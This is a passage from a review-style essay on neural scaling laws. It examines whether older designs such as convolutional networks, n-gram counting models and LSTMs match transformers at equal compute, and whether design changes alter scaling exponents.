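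Hestness and colleagues at Baidu ran the first broad test. They trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of each dataset, each about twice as large as the last. For each subset, they searched for the best model size. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

Loss fell along a power law in every domain. The exponent ranged from about 0.07 for language to 0.3 or more for speech and images, but changing the method within a domain barely changed it.

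| Task | What differed | Exponents for data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTM or recurrent highway network, another recurrent design | 0.066 for both |
| Predicting characters | Two optimizers, SGD and Adam | 0.094 and 0.095 |
| Recognizing speech | Deep Speech 2 or a model that uses attention | 0.30 for both |

Adam lowered the loss by about 5 percent at every dataset size. With an exponent that small, training on about 1.7 times as much text would give the same improvement. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs move the curve down without making it steeper, and they had not yet found anything that changed the exponent. If so, researchers could compare designs on small datasets, which takes less computing power, and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

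This is good evidence about the methods compared, but most of them were closely related. Both word models were recurrent networks, all the image models were variants of one convolutional design, and none of the models was a transformer. The experiments also measured how loss changed with the amount of data, not with compute.

The tuning is another weakness. When a language model fell behind the power law on larger datasets, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones. That was sensible and usually closed much of the gap, but tuning until the points return to a line makes a researcher less likely to discover that a method really scales worse. Deep Speech 2 drifted off the trend on the largest datasets, while the attention model was easier to train. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes power laws as only a good candidate for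 the true shape, because such studies rarely use statistical tests or try other formulas.

### Exponents from the structure of data

Different designs may share an exponent because it comes from the data. In language, a few patterns are very common and a huge number are rare, and the frequency of the kth most common pattern is roughly proportional to k^(−α). Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives a power law from this with a deliberately simple model. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a picture of deep learning but believes it captures a true cause. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to model size and compute.

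Suppose the kth most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), and a program learns a pattern once it has seen it. After D examples, it has probably seen every pattern more frequent than about 1 in D, which means roughly the D^(1/α) most common ones. The remaining loss is the total frequency of the patterns it hasn't seen, which falls as D^(−(α−1)/α). If α is 1.5, loss falls as D^(−1/3), so a thousand times more data covers a hundred times as many patterns and reduces the loss to a tenth. This power law depends on some patterns being more common than others. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* shows that loss would fall exponentially if all patterns were equally common.

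This calculation does not include the design of the model. Zou and colleagues also consider a learner that must see a pattern several times before learning it, and the exponent stays the same. A method that must see a pattern ten times needs about ten times as much data at every scale as a method that must see it once. This could explain why Hestness and colleagues saw curves move up or down without changing slope.

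The design matters again when model size is the limit. Zou and colleagues give the exponent for size as γ(α−1), where γ is a number up to 1 that measures how efficiently the design turns parameters into learned patterns. With α at 1.5, a design with γ = 1 has a size exponent of 0.5 and one with γ = 0.5 has 0.25. If compute is divided optimally between size and data, the compute exponents are 0.20 and 0.14, so the less efficient design falls further behind as compute grows. The theory supports equal exponents for data, but it doesn't determine γ for an LSTM or any other real design, so whether their compute exponents are equal remains open.

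### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, explain fixed exponents differently. They argue that loss would follow much the same power laws even if the frequencies in the data were different, because the exponents come from general features of how language models work:

- *Training time.* A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the probabilities concentrate on a few words, the signal that corrects the model weakens, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of one third.
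- *Width.* A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the width.
- *Depth.* Successive layers do similar work, and their errors partly average out. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

When a model's width and depth are in the best proportion, their scaling laws combine to give model size an exponent of one third. Data also has an exponent of one third, since each training step normally uses new text. Compute then has an exponent of one sixth, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Changes in data, design or optimizer should affect only the coefficients. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a recent optimizer that seems to train models faster than Adam by a constant factor.

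Liu and Gore find that these exponents fit the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. For Chinchilla, the published exponent for data was 0.28, and a later refit of the same experiments gave 0.37. They note that both are near one third. But these two analyses of the same experiments differ by 0.09, so fits like these could easily hide a modest difference between two methods.

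All three families are also transformers, so the fits support the idea that moderate changes to a transformer don't change the exponents, but they provide little evidence about whether replacing an LSTM with a transformer would. An LSTM language model also uses softmax, so the exponent for training time might apply to it too. Liu and Gore derived the law for depth from the behaviour of transformer layers, however, so it may not. They present universality as a hypothesis and expect that there may be other classes of model with better exponents.

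The theory based on data structure predicts a different exponent for data. Liu and Gore report that one such analysis derives a value of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of language. This agrees with early training, but later training is steeper, with an exponent closer to one third. They suggest that each theory may describe a different stage. If so, comparing two methods early in training could be misleading about how they compare later.

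### Cases where the design changes the exponent

Droppo and Elibol (2021), two Amazon researchers, compared an LSTM with a transformer in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained both designs on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. They chose a good ratio of width to depth for each design, trained models of several sizes, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute.

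The LSTM and transformer curves approached the same irreducible loss, 0.306, with compute exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the reducible loss would take 64 times the compute with the LSTM and 34 times with the transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, and Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to become more efficient as models grew. If these trends continue, an LSTM will need about 5 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10,000 times the compute at which the curves cross, and about 27 times as much to match one trained with 100 million times that amount.

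The exact exponents are uncertain. Droppo and Elibol give no margins of error for them and describe only one learning-rate schedule for both designs. They estimated the irreducible loss at 0.316 in a separate experiment in the same paper, and changing that estimate by 0.01 would alter the two exponents by different amounts. Gundlach and colleagues later found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs on text as well, which makes the result more convincing.

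Wang's *Coupled Scaling* offers a theory of when exponents should differ. Suppose again that a task consists of components ranked by their contribution to the loss, which is proportional to j^(−b) for the jth component. A method that learns them strictly in order of importance gets an exponent of b − 1. Another may miss an important component for a long time while it learns less important ones. If a method has had the capacity to learn N components and has learned the top N^ρ without a gap, where ρ is at most 1, its exponent lies between ρ(b − 1) and the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. With b at 1.6, a method that learns in perfect order has an exponent of 0.6, while one with ρ at 0.25 has an exponent between 0.15 and 0.40, even though the task and the limit are the same for both.

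The paper also collects experiments by others. Building the right symmetry into networks that predict forces between atoms changes their exponents. On artificial languages with a nested structure, convolutional networks improve faster than transformers, because their local filters match the way the sentences were built. Convolutional networks are the older design, so the newer method doesn't always have the larger exponent.

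Under the universality hypothesis, Liu and Gore expect that running some of a transformer's layers repeatedly will change only the coefficients. But Wang describes a transformer that runs its middle layers twice and has a steeper compute curve than a version without the repetition, though the two have almost the same number of parameters and operations per token. The models also differed in width and other parts of the design, so the repetition may not be the cause.

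Wang also cites evidence on the other side. One study found that the exponents for data stayed stable under several changes of method, and in another, forecasts for different optimizers were more reliable when all the optimizers shared the same exponents. Wang's own contribution is mathematical. He proposes an experiment to test whether the order of learning predicts the exponent, but does not run it.

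These results suggest that a new optimizer or a modest redesign usually leaves the exponent unchanged. The exponent is more likely to change when a design alters which patterns a model can easily represent, as when attention replaces a fixed-size memory. This reading is tentative because most of the fits cover a limited range of scale.

### What this implies for an old method at very large scale

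The table starts with an old method that needs about three times the compute of a new one, and shows what happens after both receive a million times more compute. It leaves out the irreducible loss and sets the new method's starting loss at 1. The old method's exponent is 0.167, close to the one sixth that Liu and Gore propose. The new method has the same exponent except in the middle row, where it is 0.197, as in the speech experiment.

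| Assumption | Loss at the start (old, new) | Loss after a million times more compute (old, new) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exponents | 1.20, 1.00 | 0.120, 0.100 | 3 at both points |
| Larger exponent for the new method | 1.20, 1.00 | 0.120, 0.066 | 3, rising to 36 |
| Old design cannot represent part of the task, worth 0.15 | 1.20, 1.00 | 0.255, 0.100 | 3.6, then no amount of compute is enough |

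The gap in loss shrinks in every row, but the practical consequences differ greatly. If the exponents are equal, anyone with three times the compute can keep using the old method. If the old method's exponent is smaller, it eventually needs too much compute to be practical for the largest training runs. If its exponent were larger, as it is for convolutional networks on those artificial languages, the old method would catch up once compute had grown about 1,400-fold.

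Experiments have to cover a wide range of compute to distinguish these cases. With the speech exponents, the gain would grow only from 3 to about 4.5 over a tenfold range, and slightly better tuning of one method could produce that much change. Over a ten-thousandfold range, the gain would reach about 16, which is much harder to attribute to tuning.

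## Do older image networks match vision transformers at equal scale?

In image recognition, vision transformers began to replace convolutional networks in late 2020. The common explanation is that convolution's built-in assumptions help only when images are scarce. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) still summarizes earlier research as showing that convolutional networks perform better when training data is limited, while transformers commonly perform better with enough data.

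Most of the evidence comes from one test, ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's accuracy is the percentage of 50,000 other photographs that it classifies correctly on its first guess. Researchers often train a network on a larger collection first (pre-training) and then briefly on ImageNet (fine-tuning). The older network in these comparisons is usually a ResNet, a convolutional design from 2015 with shortcuts between layers that make very deep networks trainable.

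### Where the belief comes from

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer and compared it with ResNets trained on three image collections: ImageNet, a larger version of it with 14 million images, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million. With ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. With JFT-300M, they scored higher. On random subsets of JFT-300M, the learning curves crossed, as they had for decision trees and logistic regression. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both had 9 million images, but better when they had 90 million or more.

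The best transformer also used less compute in the headline comparison. It reached 88.55 percent after 2,500 core-days of pre-training (a core-day is one core of a Google TPU chip running for a day), while the best ResNet reached 87.54 percent after 9,900. But the two networks differed in more than their design, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the optimizer and training schedule also affect efficiency, so they trained a range of transformers and ResNets on JFT-300M with the same optimizer. The transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute as the ResNets to reach the same average score over five test sets.

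Their results show how the advantage on ImageNet changed with scale. Compute is in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), and the ResNet figure in the middle row is interpolated between two of their networks.

| ImageNet accuracy | Compute, transformer | Compute, ResNet | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 80.7% | 55 | 96 | 1.7 |
| about 84.4% | 196 | 450 | 2.3 |
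| about 87.2% | 1,567 | 3,306 | 2.1 |

The gain stays near 2 while the transformer's compute grows 28-fold. Three data points are too few to be conclusive, but they fit a constant advantage better than a growing one. The advantage is less clear with a cleaned-up version of the ImageNet labels, where one ResNet scored 89.69 percent with 563 exaFLOPs and a transformer scored 89.43 percent with 783.

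The claim that transformers "scale better" therefore combines two findings. As the amount of data grew, transformers went from performing worse than the ResNets to performing better. When data was already plentiful, adding compute left their lead over this particular kind of ResNet at roughly a factor of two.

ResNets also improve with more images. Three years earlier, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) had trained a standard 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M, although about a fifth of the automatically generated labels were wrong. When they used the network to find objects in photographs, its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training images, from 10 million to 300 million. Banko and Brill had found the same pattern for confusable words. On ImageNet, pre-training raised accuracy from 77.5 to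 79.2 percent, a modest gain from more than 200 times as many images.

Larger networks gained more from the extra data. In object detection, pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet added 1.87 points for a 50-layer ResNet and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier study had found that performance levelled off at 100 million images, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to its smaller networks. They thought their own results underestimated the value of the data, because they went through the images only four times, which took two months on 50 graphics processors, and used settings developed for a million images. The best ResNet in the 2020 comparison supports this view. It used the same 300 million images and scored 8 points higher, with a much wider network and far more training.

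### Convolutional networks on 4 billion images

By 2020 the ResNet was five years old, and researchers had improved on it. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) lists results for a newer convolutional network, NFNet-F4+, and for the best of the original vision transformers. Both used JFT-300M, the dataset used to make the case for transformers. NFNet-F4+ scored higher with less compute, reaching 89.2 percent after 1,860 core-days, compared with 88.55 percent after 2,300 for the transformer. *CoAtNet* (2021), a hybrid of the two designs, reached 89.77 percent with training resources similar to NFNet-F4+'s.

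Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained NFNets of increasing depth and width on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labelled images. The training runs used between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. They otherwise left the design unchanged and tuned only simple settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

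The convolutional networks' held-out loss fell along a straight line against compute on logarithmic axes, so it follows a power law, as it does for language transformers. As compute grew, it was best to increase model size and the number of passes through the training data at the same rate, which resembles the Chinchilla rule for language models. The largest network, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and 90.4 percent when Smith and colleagues trained it on several altered copies of each image at once.

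Smith and colleagues took the transformer results from two papers, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) and *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023). Those transformers were trained on TPU-v3 chips, so the team measured their speed on TPU-v4 chips to estimate how long training would have taken there.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours, TPU-v4 | Core-hours, TPU-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
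| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3–90.4% | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

The NFNet uses 8 to 15 percent fewer core-hours than the two transformers with similar scores on the newer TPU-v4 chips, but 9 to 19 percent more on the older TPU-v3 chips. (Smith and colleagues' text gives the NFNet's TPU-v3 figure as "250" core-hours, evidently meaning 250 thousand.) They note that they optimized the NFNets for TPU-v4. Which design needs fewer core-hours therefore depends on the hardware, and a difference of this size shouldn't count in favor of either design.

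The match in accuracy is real but not very precise. The difference between 90.4 and 90.45 percent is 25 photographs out of 50,000, well within the variation between training runs. But at this level, small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in compute. ViT-G/14 used 2.3 times the compute of ViT-g/14 and scored only 0.25 points higher, so a tenth of a point corresponds to about 1.4 times the compute. A fourfold compute advantage for transformers would have produced a gap of about 0.4 points, much larger than the one observed. A 1.4-fold advantage for either design would be very hard to detect.

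More careful measurement of these networks wouldn't fix the comparison's other weaknesses. The transformers came from other teams, which pre-trained them on 3 billion images rather than the 4 billion used for the NFNets, and fine-tuned them differently. All the results concern one benchmark, ImageNet. Zhai and colleagues also tested how well their transformer learned ImageNet's categories from only ten photographs each (it scored 84.86 percent), but Smith and colleagues report no such test for NFNets. Smith and colleagues also found that the network with the lowest pre-training loss wasn't always the most accurate on ImageNet, so a tie on ImageNet doesn't imply a tie in loss.

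The experiment doesn't compare how quickly the two designs improve with scale. Smith and colleagues plot held-out loss only for NFNets, do not report an exponent, and have no transformers trained on the same images. The two designs match at around 110,000 to 130,000 core-hours, but their performance curves could cross there. *Getting ViT in Shape* reports that transformers' exponent for data stayed near 0.65 whichever dimension of the network varied, but NFNets have no corresponding figure. Transformers have also been scaled further. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that performance was still increasing at that size, and whether NFNets would match it is a matter of extrapolation.

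NFNets are not really an old method, either, since they appeared in 2021, a few months after the first vision transformer, and include years of improvements to the ResNet. Their success is evidence that convolution is not a handicap at this scale, but it doesn't show that a network from 2015 would have done as well.

Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pre-trained transformers outperform pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair evaluation. This seems right, and is more careful than the claim in their title. They add that transformers may have practical advantages, such as using similar components for images and other kinds of data, that could justify preferring them even if the two designs are equally accurate.

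### How much of the gap was the training recipe?

Comparisons of old and new designs often change the training recipe too. The new network gets the latest optimizer, schedule and data augmentation, while the old network's score comes from a paper written years earlier. Three studies separated the effect of the design from the effect of the training recipe by retraining ResNets.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, started with a 200-layer ResNet that scored 79.0 percent on ImageNet. Better training alone raised this to 82.2 percent, and two small design changes, common since 2018, added another 1.2 points. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from training. The largest contributions were 1.5 points from reducing weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and 1.3 from label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain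 of its answers.

These ingredients interact. Training for 350 passes over the data instead of 90 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point because the network overfitted, and it helped only after Bello and colleagues added safeguards against overfitting. Dropout also reduced accuracy until they lowered the weight decay. A researcher who tried each change separately could have rejected both and concluded that the old design had reached its limit.

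Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, changed only the training recipe. Their best recipe raised the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from the usual 76.1 percent to 80.4 percent, but it used 600 passes over the data instead of 90, so part of the gain came from additional compute. Their shortest recipe reached 78.1 percent with 100 passes over smaller images, which takes a little over half the compute of the usual recipe. About 2 of the 4.3 points therefore required no extra compute.

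They then compared this ResNet with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about the same number of parameters. They tuned a training recipe for each network, using the same number of passes through the training data, and trained both networks with each recipe.

| Network | Recipe tuned for the ResNet | Recipe tuned for the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

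Each network beats the other when both are trained with its own recipe, so using the same recipe for both doesn't make the comparison fair. Comparing each network's best result is better, and gives the transformer a lead of 0.5 points. Comparing the usual ResNet-50 score of 76.1 percent with DeiT-S's original 79.8 percent would give a lead of 3.7 points, most of it due to the training recipe.

Even a half-point gap is more than chance would usually produce. When Wightman and colleagues trained the same ResNet 100 times with different random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of about 0.5. On a newer set of 10,000 test photographs, the transformer led by 1.3 points when each network used its own training recipe. Tuning therefore removed most, but not all, of the transformer's advantage. DeiT-S was also trained on ImageNet alone, where the first vision transformers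 had done poorly, so their weakness on small datasets was also partly due to their training recipe.

### Rebuilding a ResNet step by step

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked which transformer features a convolutional network could adopt without using attention. They changed a 50-layer ResNet one step at a time until it resembled Swin, a vision transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image. They kept the number of operations per image roughly the same throughout.

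| Change | Points added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe | 2.7 | 78.8% |
| Different distribution of layers between stages | 0.6 | 79.4% |
| Reading the image in patches | 0.1 | 79.5% |
| Separate filters for each channel, and a wider network | 1.0 | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 0.1 | 80.6% |
| Filters moved to the start of each block and enlarged from 3×3 to 7×7 | 0.0 | 80.6% |
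| Fewer activation functions | 0.7 | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers, of a different type | 0.2 | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 0.5 | 82.0% |

The convolutional network started 5.2 points behind the smallest Swin transformer, which scored 81.3 percent. The recipe added 2.7 points, closing about half the gap, and the design changes added another 3.2, putting the convolutional network ahead. No single design change added more than a point. The individual figures also depend on the order of the steps. For example, moving the filters lowered the score by 0.7 points, which enlarging them then recovered.

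The resulting network, ConvNeXt, still matched the Swin transformer when both were trained on more data. After pre-training on 14 million images, the large version of ConvNeXt scored 87.5 percent, and the Swin transformer of the same size scored 87.3 percent. ConvNeXt also scored 0.9 points higher on object detection. When Liu and colleagues arranged ConvNeXt's blocks like those of the original vision transformer, the two networks scored within 0.2 points of each other at all three sizes. A network could therefore match a transformer's accuracy without attention, at least with up to 14 million images.

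ConvNeXt is an unusual case of an old design catching up. Every change in the table imitates a transformer, but Liu and colleagues point out that convolutional researchers had already studied each one separately during the previous decade. Liu and colleagues chose which ones to combine by following the transformer's design.

The result also depends on which convolutional network is used for comparison. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) compares networks that use about 4 billion operations per image, after pre-training on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet. A plain vision transformer had an error rate of 20.6 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for ResNet-50 and 18.4 percent for RegNetY, a convolutional design from 2020. In these experiments, transformers outperformed the best convolutional networks only when they had large-scale pre-training and a few convolutional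 layers in place of the step that cuts the image into patches.

Gains from better training recipes on ImageNet may not carry over to web-scale training. Much of the improvement came from techniques that prevent overfitting to a million images, and Bello and colleagues note that researchers leave out many of these when they pre-train on 300 million. With that much data, the optimizer, the schedule and the shape of the network probably matter more. The studies explain much of the gap between published ImageNet scores, but we can't tell from them how much of the factor of two in the 2020 scaling study came from poor tuning.

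### Simpler networks

MLP-Mixer, designed by Tolstikhin and colleagues, combines information from different parts of an image without convolution or attention. It cuts the image into patches and represents them as a table, with one row of numbers for each patch. One small, fully connected network processes every row, which combines information within a patch, and another processes every column, which combines information across patches. The layers alternate between the two.

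Mixer did clearly worse than a transformer when trained on little data. The large version was 4.4 points behind after training on ImageNet alone, 1.6 behind after 14 million images and 0.8 behind after 300 million. For a smaller pair of models, however, the gap grew from 3.2 points with ImageNet to 4.0 with 14 million images. The best Mixer reached 87.94 percent accuracy, 0.6 points less than the best of the original vision transformers and 1.3 less than NFNet-F4+. But it took 1,010 core-days to train, roughly half as many as either of those models, so the gap would probably be smaller at equal compute.

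Mixer relies less than the ResNet on neighbouring pixels being related. Tolstikhin and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which preserves all the information but separates neighbouring pixels. The ResNet's accuracy fell by about 75 percent and Mixer's by about 45 percent. Mixer still lost a good deal of accuracy because it processes the image in patches, which also relies on nearby pixels belonging together. Mixer is newer than the vision transformer and borrows from its design, so its results are evidence that a simple method can come close to the vision transformer, but not that an old method can.

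A plain, fully connected network, like those Cireșan's group trained on handwritten digits, has no such assumption. It treats an image as a list of numbers, and would learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) tests such networks with many parameters and extensive pre-training, and concludes that enough scale makes up for their poor inductive bias. Its networks reached 95 percent on CIFAR-10, a test with tiny photographs in ten categories, but only 58 percent on ImageNet with the cleaned-up labels. The best original vision transformer scored 99.5 and 90.7 percent on the same two tests.

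The plain networks trailed by more than 30 points on ImageNet, so it is hard to say that scale made up for their lack of built-in assumptions. However, they had far fewer resources, since all the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, and their accuracy was still improving with scale. The study also found that, as computing power grows, plain networks should use more of it on additional examples than other designs do. This is expected of a method with few built-in assumptions, and it suggests that a plain network would need an enormous number of images to catch up, if it could catch up at all.

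### Comparisons from 2025

More recent comparisons of the two designs have often used smaller, specialized datasets. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tests two systems for detecting objects in aerial and satellite images. Both used the same detector, one with a 95-million-parameter convolutional network inside it and the other with a 97-million-parameter transformer. The convolutional system led by 11 points on a standard detection score on one dataset, and by less on a larger one. The narrower lead on the larger dataset supports the belief that transformers need more data, but both datasets are far too small to test this at web scale.

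A team at Meta ran a much larger experiment on a different part of the method, the training signal. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compares CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions, with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images alone. CLIP usually did better when a language model had to answer questions about a picture. Many researchers credited the captions, although the two kinds of model had usually trained on different images.

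The Meta team trained image-only models and CLIP models on the same web images, using networks of up to 7 billion parameters. The image-only models improved faster than CLIP as the data and networks grew, and they were still improving at the largest size. They matched CLIP on a wide range of tests, including questions about pictures, despite using less information per example. Part of their earlier deficit therefore came from the choice of training images.

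The captions still influenced training indirectly. The images came from MetaCLIP, a collection whose creators selected images by matching their captions against a long list of concepts. The experiment shows that a network can do without captions during training, but not that it would do as well on images selected without them.

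## Do older language models match transformers at equal scale?

Convolutional networks matched transformers on images after researchers updated their design and training methods. Language is a harder test for older methods. Transformers replaced two kinds of language model, those that count word sequences and recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and researchers have since built much larger versions of both.

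### Counting sequences in trillions of tokens

Google's 2007 model was built from two trillion words of text, but it counted only sequences of up to five words, because a table of longer sequences quickly becomes too large to store. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids the table by sorting every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. Counting a phrase of any length in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds. The team indexed 5 trillion tokens in all.

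To predict the next token, the program finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and counts which tokens followed it. Using 360 billion tokens of text, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47 percent of the time. A conventional five-word model using the same text did so 29 percent of the time. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, the program did so over 75 percent of the time. Some of these long matches are probably quotations or standard phrases. Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, but they say it is hard to separate contamination from ordinary quotation.

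The counts also improved neural models. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, which gives these losses on held-out text (converted from perplexities):

| Neural model | Parameters | Loss alone | Loss with counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.27 |
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 1.87 | 1.77 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.76 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
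| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 1.69 | 1.49 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 1.54 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

With the counts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a lower loss than the 70-billion-parameter version without them. GPT-Neo and GPT-J improved even though the counts came from the text they were trained on, so the counts preserved details that the networks had not learned. The benefit shrinks as the networks grow, and it didn't carry over to writing. In preliminary tests, the combined model sometimes produced a completely irrelevant word and then went off topic, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is not ready to replace neural models.

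### Why counting fails on new sequences

The table has no row for counting alone because its loss would be infinite. At more than half of all positions, the longest match had only one continuation in the corpus, and that continuation was correct 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the program gave the correct token a probability of zero. This happened for at least one token in eight.

Smoothing, as in Kneser-Ney, would make the loss finite, but it wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which is that a counting model treats every sequence as unrelated to every other. If the corpus contains "the vet weighed the rabbit" a thousand times, the model learns nothing from this about "the vet weighed the ferret". A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists, so training on the first sentence also improves its predictions for the second.

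More text improves the older models only slowly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10^22 possible sequences of five, several billion times as many as there are tokens in the 5-trillion-token index. Most are nonsense, but new documents contain many sensible sequences that nobody has written before. In the 360-billion-token corpus the average match was only about 8 tokens long, whereas a transformer can use thousands of tokens of context. If match length grows with the logarithm of the corpus size, as it does for idealized random text, ten times as much text would add less than one token to the average match.

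### Where the LSTM stopped improving

An LSTM generalizes between similar words just as a transformer does, so any disadvantage must have another source. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that source in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by measuring loss separately at each position in the text. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same 23 billion tokens of web pages, in windows of 1,024 tokens.

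The LSTMs predicted the first tokens in a window as well as transformers with the same number of parameters. A model's loss normally falls along the window because later tokens have more context. The LSTMs' loss stopped falling after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' kept falling to the end. The two designs would therefore have looked about equal on test passages of 50 tokens, but the LSTMs would have fallen further behind on longer ones.

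The usual explanation is that an LSTM's memory has a fixed size. Each new token overwrites part of that memory before the model has processed the later text that determines which details matter, whereas a transformer keeps a separate record of every token. If a name appears on the first page and not again until the third, the transformer can look up the first mention, but the LSTM can use it only if the name is still in its memory.

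Kaplan and colleagues compared models by their number of parameters, not by compute. Gábor Melis and colleagues had also shown in 2017 that tuning can improve an LSTM considerably. Better tuning might have lowered the whole curve or moved the plateau, but it seems less likely to have removed a plateau that began so early in the context window.

One experiment suggests that LSTMs could catch up. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) gave a GPT-style transformer the same number of hours on the same hardware as a modified LSTM that processed text ten times as fast as a standard one. The transformer had the lower loss at every budget tested, but the LSTM's loss fell more steeply as the budget grew, and the fitted lines would cross at about 50,000 hours. This contradicts the speech experiment by Droppo and Elibol and the text experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, which both found a steeper curve for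 the transformer. The crossing point lies beyond the data and is sensitive to small errors in either slope, so it is weak evidence that LSTMs would catch up.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

An LSTM's slow training was a separate handicap from its memory. Its memory c changes at every step t according to

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × n_t

where n_t is new information, the forget gate f_t sets how much old memory to retain, and the input gate i_t sets how much new information to add. In a standard LSTM, the network computes both gates from the current word and its own previous output. It therefore can't start on word 500 until it has finished word 499.

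Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, computed the gates from the current word alone, so all the gates can be computed at once. Each step then multiplies the state c by a and adds b. Two such steps in a row combine into one step of the same form, since a₂(a₁c + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)c + (a₂b₁ + b₂). A chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, keep merging the results the same way, and process 4,096 steps in about 12 rounds.

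They also removed the output gate and the functions that kept values between −1 and 1. The simplified LSTM has a fixed-size memory, a forget gate and an input gate, and needs 15 to 38 percent of the original parameters. A training step on sequences of 4,096 tokens ran 1,361 times faster than with a plain implementation of the original LSTM, but most people use a highly optimized one.

Because of this change, a single layer of the simplified LSTM can't use its own memory when it sets the gates. On a test that requires copying certain tokens and ignoring the rest, one layer scored 38 percent, but three layers scored 96 percent, because the upper layers receive information about earlier tokens from the layers below.

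In the only language test, Feng and colleagues trained small models on the works of Shakespeare, one character at a time. The simplified LSTM reached a loss of 1.555 after 625 training steps, and the transformer reached 1.547 after 2,000. The models effectively tied, but the dataset was so small that the transformer eventually overfitted, so the test provides almost no evidence about how they compare when data is abundant. Feng and colleagues had only graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory, but they expect the result to hold at larger scale because newer recurrent models work in similar ways.

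### The xLSTM

A larger test used the xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM by the group of Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers of the Llama-2 design. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of web text.

The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. This seems to be because its layers take less compute to run. Among models of the best size for their budget, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. The compute an xLSTM saves on attention allows a larger model on the same budget.

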